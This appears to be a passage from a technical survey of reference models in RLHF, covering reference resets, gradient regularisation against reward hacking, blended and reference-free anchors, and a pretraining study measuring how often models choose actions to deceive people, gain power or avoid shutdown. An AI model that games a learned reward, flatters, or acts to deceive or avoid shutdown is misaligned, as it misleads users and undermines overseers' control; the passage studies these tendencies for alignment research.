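A developer can also replace the reference with the current policy during a run. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of ProRL did this because training with verifiable rewards stalled after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference came to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same remedy, in which a recent snapshot of the policy becomes the new reference and the optimiser is restarted. This method keeps the KL penalty, which DAPO drops, because the penalty kept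 the model's outputs varied and training stable.

A penalised objective should produce some stalling, since the pulls of the reward and the penalty cancel at the optimum. But if ProRL's β was as small as is usual in reasoning work, the ideal optimum would have been too far away to explain a stall after a few hundred steps. The estimator may be partly responsible, because the survey's formula for ProRL's update puts K3 in the loss, where it pulls very hard on tokens that have become rare.

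In the ideal case, resets only loosen the anchor. Each round multiplies the latest reference by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_ref exp( k r/β ),

which is the optimum of a single run at β/k with the original reference. In the four-answer example with the first reference, agreement falls from 40% to 23% after one round at β = 0.5, then to 10% and 4%. If the labellers like flattery instead, the same three rounds raise it from 40% to 68%, 86% and 94%. Resets therefore weaken the reference's protection against a bad reward as quickly as they remove its flaws. They don't change the proportions of equally rewarded answers in the ideal case, but in a real run they can make drift permanent. If the ratio of warm to plain corrections drifts from 1.5 to 2 before a reset, the penalty afterwards holds it near 2.

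In practice, runs with resets can do better than this equivalence suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models trained to summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judges and smaller ones supplied the training reward. The researchers tuned β separately for each method and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the large model scored a policy's summary higher than a human-written one.

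| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 got similar scores from the small reward model after 1,200 steps, roughly as the formula predicts, but the true score was much higher with resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the steps where a reset would have happened. In every round, this schedule has the same ideal optimum as resetting. It beat a constant β but not the resets.

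Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to sharp peaks in the learned reward. Suppose two nearly identical answers get very different scores. If true quality changes smoothly from one answer to the next, at least one of the scores must be wrong. To make this precise, they consider pairs of answers no more than δ apart whose scores differ by more than K, and assume that true rewards at that distance differ by at most Lδ, which is less than K. If P is the probability that two samples from the policy form such a pair, the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

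2 ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² P.

A policy on a sharp reward peak produces many such pairs, so its reward model is inaccurate where the policy now operates. In a Pythia run, the size of the gradient kept falling after the reward had levelled off in each round. The reward's sensitivity to small random changes in the weights also fell, as did the reward model's error. Resetting the reference then starts the next round from a region where the reward model is fairly accurate, and the penalty keeps the policy near that region. Lowering β doesn't do this, because the penalty still pulls the policy toward the first reference.

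The measurements fit this account, but the proof covers policies with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, not language models. The proof also doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong. A reward model that favours flattery on every prompt could have such a region, so the argument gives no reason to expect resets to reduce sycophancy.

If flatness helps, a developer can aim for it directly with gradient regularisation, which subtracts γ times the squared size of the reward's gradient from the objective and needs no reference model. The next table compares the methods by win rate on chat, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, and by accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where the reward came from an exact check or from a small AI judge.

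| Task and Qwen2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
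| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. Resets were no better than a fixed reference on chat overall, so their large advantage on summaries may not extend to other tasks. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5B chat experiment with new SFT and reward models, gradient regularisation won twice and resets won once, in the run with the most accurate reward model. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the KL penalty, because the researchers put it in the loss, where Shah and colleagues found it less effective than in the reward, and didn't tune β for mathematics. They measured only success at the trained task, so the scores wouldn't show whether a method with no reference had let other skills or safe habits decay.

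### Anchoring to more than one model

Between a fixed reference and a moving one lies the option of using both. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from the initial model π₀ and from the current policy π_t:

β [ α KL(π || π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) ].

Writing out the logarithms shows that this is a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, up to a term that doesn't depend on π:

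π_blend ∝ π₀^α × π_t^(1−α).

The blend moves as the policy improves, so it gives more probability to good answers than the initial model does. But it never leaves the initial model behind. If each round reached its optimum, log π would become α log π₀ + (1 − α) log π_t + r/β plus a constant. The process settles when the policy stops changing, and solving for that point gives

π ∝ π₀ exp( r/(αβ) ).

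This is the ordinary tilted distribution with a penalty of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which He and colleagues used in their tests, the penalty is 0.005. With α = 0 there is no settling point, and the method amounts to a reset at every step. He and colleagues found that lowering α kept raising measured performance, but at zero the answers became needlessly long and 8% of them did not end properly.

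Adding the second anchor to PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, raised the win rate over the initial model from 81% to 88% on a helpfulness task. The full method also replaces reinforcement learning with weighted fine-tuning on the policy's own answers. For Qwen2-7B, it averaged 92.4% over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, although the two were nearly equal on the harmlessness task (85.8% and 85.5%). It also reached higher rewards for a given divergence, but part of that advantage comes from how its divergence was measured, which was from the blend that follows the policy.

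The same algebra applies to two fixed references. At β = 0.5, giving equal weight to the two references from the start of this section results in 13% agreement, between the 23% and 6% that they produce separately. Because the blend multiplies probabilities, either reference can nearly rule out an answer. If one model complies with a dangerous request half the time and a safety-trained one does so once in a million, the equal blend complies about once in 1,000, whereas averaging their probabilities would give one in four. Adding a safety-trained model as a second reference can therefore strongly suppress dangerous answers, but it would equally suppress useful answers that the safety-trained model almost never gives.

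### Training without a reference

Deleting the reference from a preference loss like DPO's is different from setting β to zero in reinforcement learning. The implied reward becomes β log π(y), and Liu and colleagues prove that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. This is a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, because for N possible answers

KL(π || uniform) = log N − H(π).

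*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that soft actor-critic, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, rests on the same equivalence. A uniform reference makes sense when an agent has a few sensible actions. In the four-answer example, it leaves agreement at 16% at β = 0.5, which is better than the result with the sycophantic reference. But if there are a million gibberish strings, each with a reward of −2, the optimal policy puts 99.9% of its probability on gibberish. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus ruined a small model's prose in much the same way.

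A uniform reference has a length bias too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100, so nearly all of its probability is on the longest answers allowed. Liu and colleagues' results for Mistral fit this. Answers averaged 205 tokens before training, 359 after DPO and 745 after training without the reference, which also scored lower (12.8 against 16.3). They also tried an intermediate reference, the SFT model's probability for the answer without the prompt, which gave an average of 389 tokens and a score of 13.6. So even a reference that ignores the prompt controls length, apparently because it still reflects what ordinary text looks like.

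SimPO reduces the length problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it clearly beat DPO on the two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning and did slightly worse than DPO on the two Instruct models. A preference method can therefore do well without a reference model if something else compensates for implicitly using a uniform reference.

Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, give a small example of the remaining bias. They train a small agent to prefer the actions a larger model takes with extra information over those it takes without it. Suppose the larger model picks the first of two actions 90% of the time, with or without the information. Then the first action is preferred to the second in 9% of independently drawn pairs, and the second to the first in another 9%. These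 preferences cancel, so a loss without a reference trains the agent toward choosing each action half the time. With a reference, the optimum would be to choose the actions in the reference's proportions.

They still left the reference out because the frozen small model might use the information badly, and the larger model would have to score actions that follow reasoning it didn't generate. Results got worse when they tried the larger model as the reference. Their agent also learns by imitating the larger model's full responses, which offsets some of the flattening.

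### Character and starting weights

The comparisons so far measure how well models answer, not what values they express. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested values by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, a safe one and one that would help an AI deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. The documents added to the pretraining data described situations similar to those in the questions based on articles, but none matched the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the unsafe action.

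| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the unsafe action on the article questions 34% of the time, and the model trained with added text on good behaviour did so 9% of the time. Adding that text only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including it throughout, and both approaches lowered general benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. The added text did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The two-option questions measure what a model says it would do more than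 what it does, and the results come from small models, each from a single training run.

The experiment can't show whether the anchor preserved each model's character, because the models also differed in their starting weights. Two details suggest that the starting weights account for most of the differences. Supervised fine-tuning came first and has no KL penalty, so the differences had to survive a stage with no anchor. The safety examples in the DPO data were also mostly about misuse and toxic language, so neither the preferences nor the penalty acted directly on questions about deception or power. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining.

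The model with added text on bad behaviour chose the unsafe action more often than the model with ordinary data before post-training, but less often afterwards. This reversal could not have happened if post-training had multiplied each model's odds of choosing that action by the same factor, as the tilted distribution does for a fixed reward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, a reference's rate of bad behaviour isn't a reliable guide to the final model's.

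The experiments that swapped references kept the starting weights fixed, so they isolate the anchor's effect, but only on chat quality. In theory the starting weights shouldn't matter, since the optimum depends only on the reference, the reward and β. At β = 10 the optimum should be close to the reference. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model, anchored to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 at this β, rose from 7.6 to 18.7, most of the way to the reference's score of 20.6. Tulu 2, anchored to Llama 3 70B at the same β, rose only from 8.5 to 9.8, far below the reference's 34.4. DPO compares just one stored pair of answers per prompt, and a small network can't copy everything a much larger one does, so the starting weights can still determine most of the outcome.

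A direct test would vary the starting weights and the reference independently. Tice and colleagues have released models that share an architecture, so a researcher could take the SFT versions of two of them, one trained on ordinary data and one with added text on good behaviour, and run DPO from each start with each as the reference. This would take four short runs and no new pretraining. If the unsafe choices depend on the reference, a developer can change the model's character by choosing another reference. If they depend on the starting weights, a different reference or a smaller β would do little, and the developer would have to change the training data.
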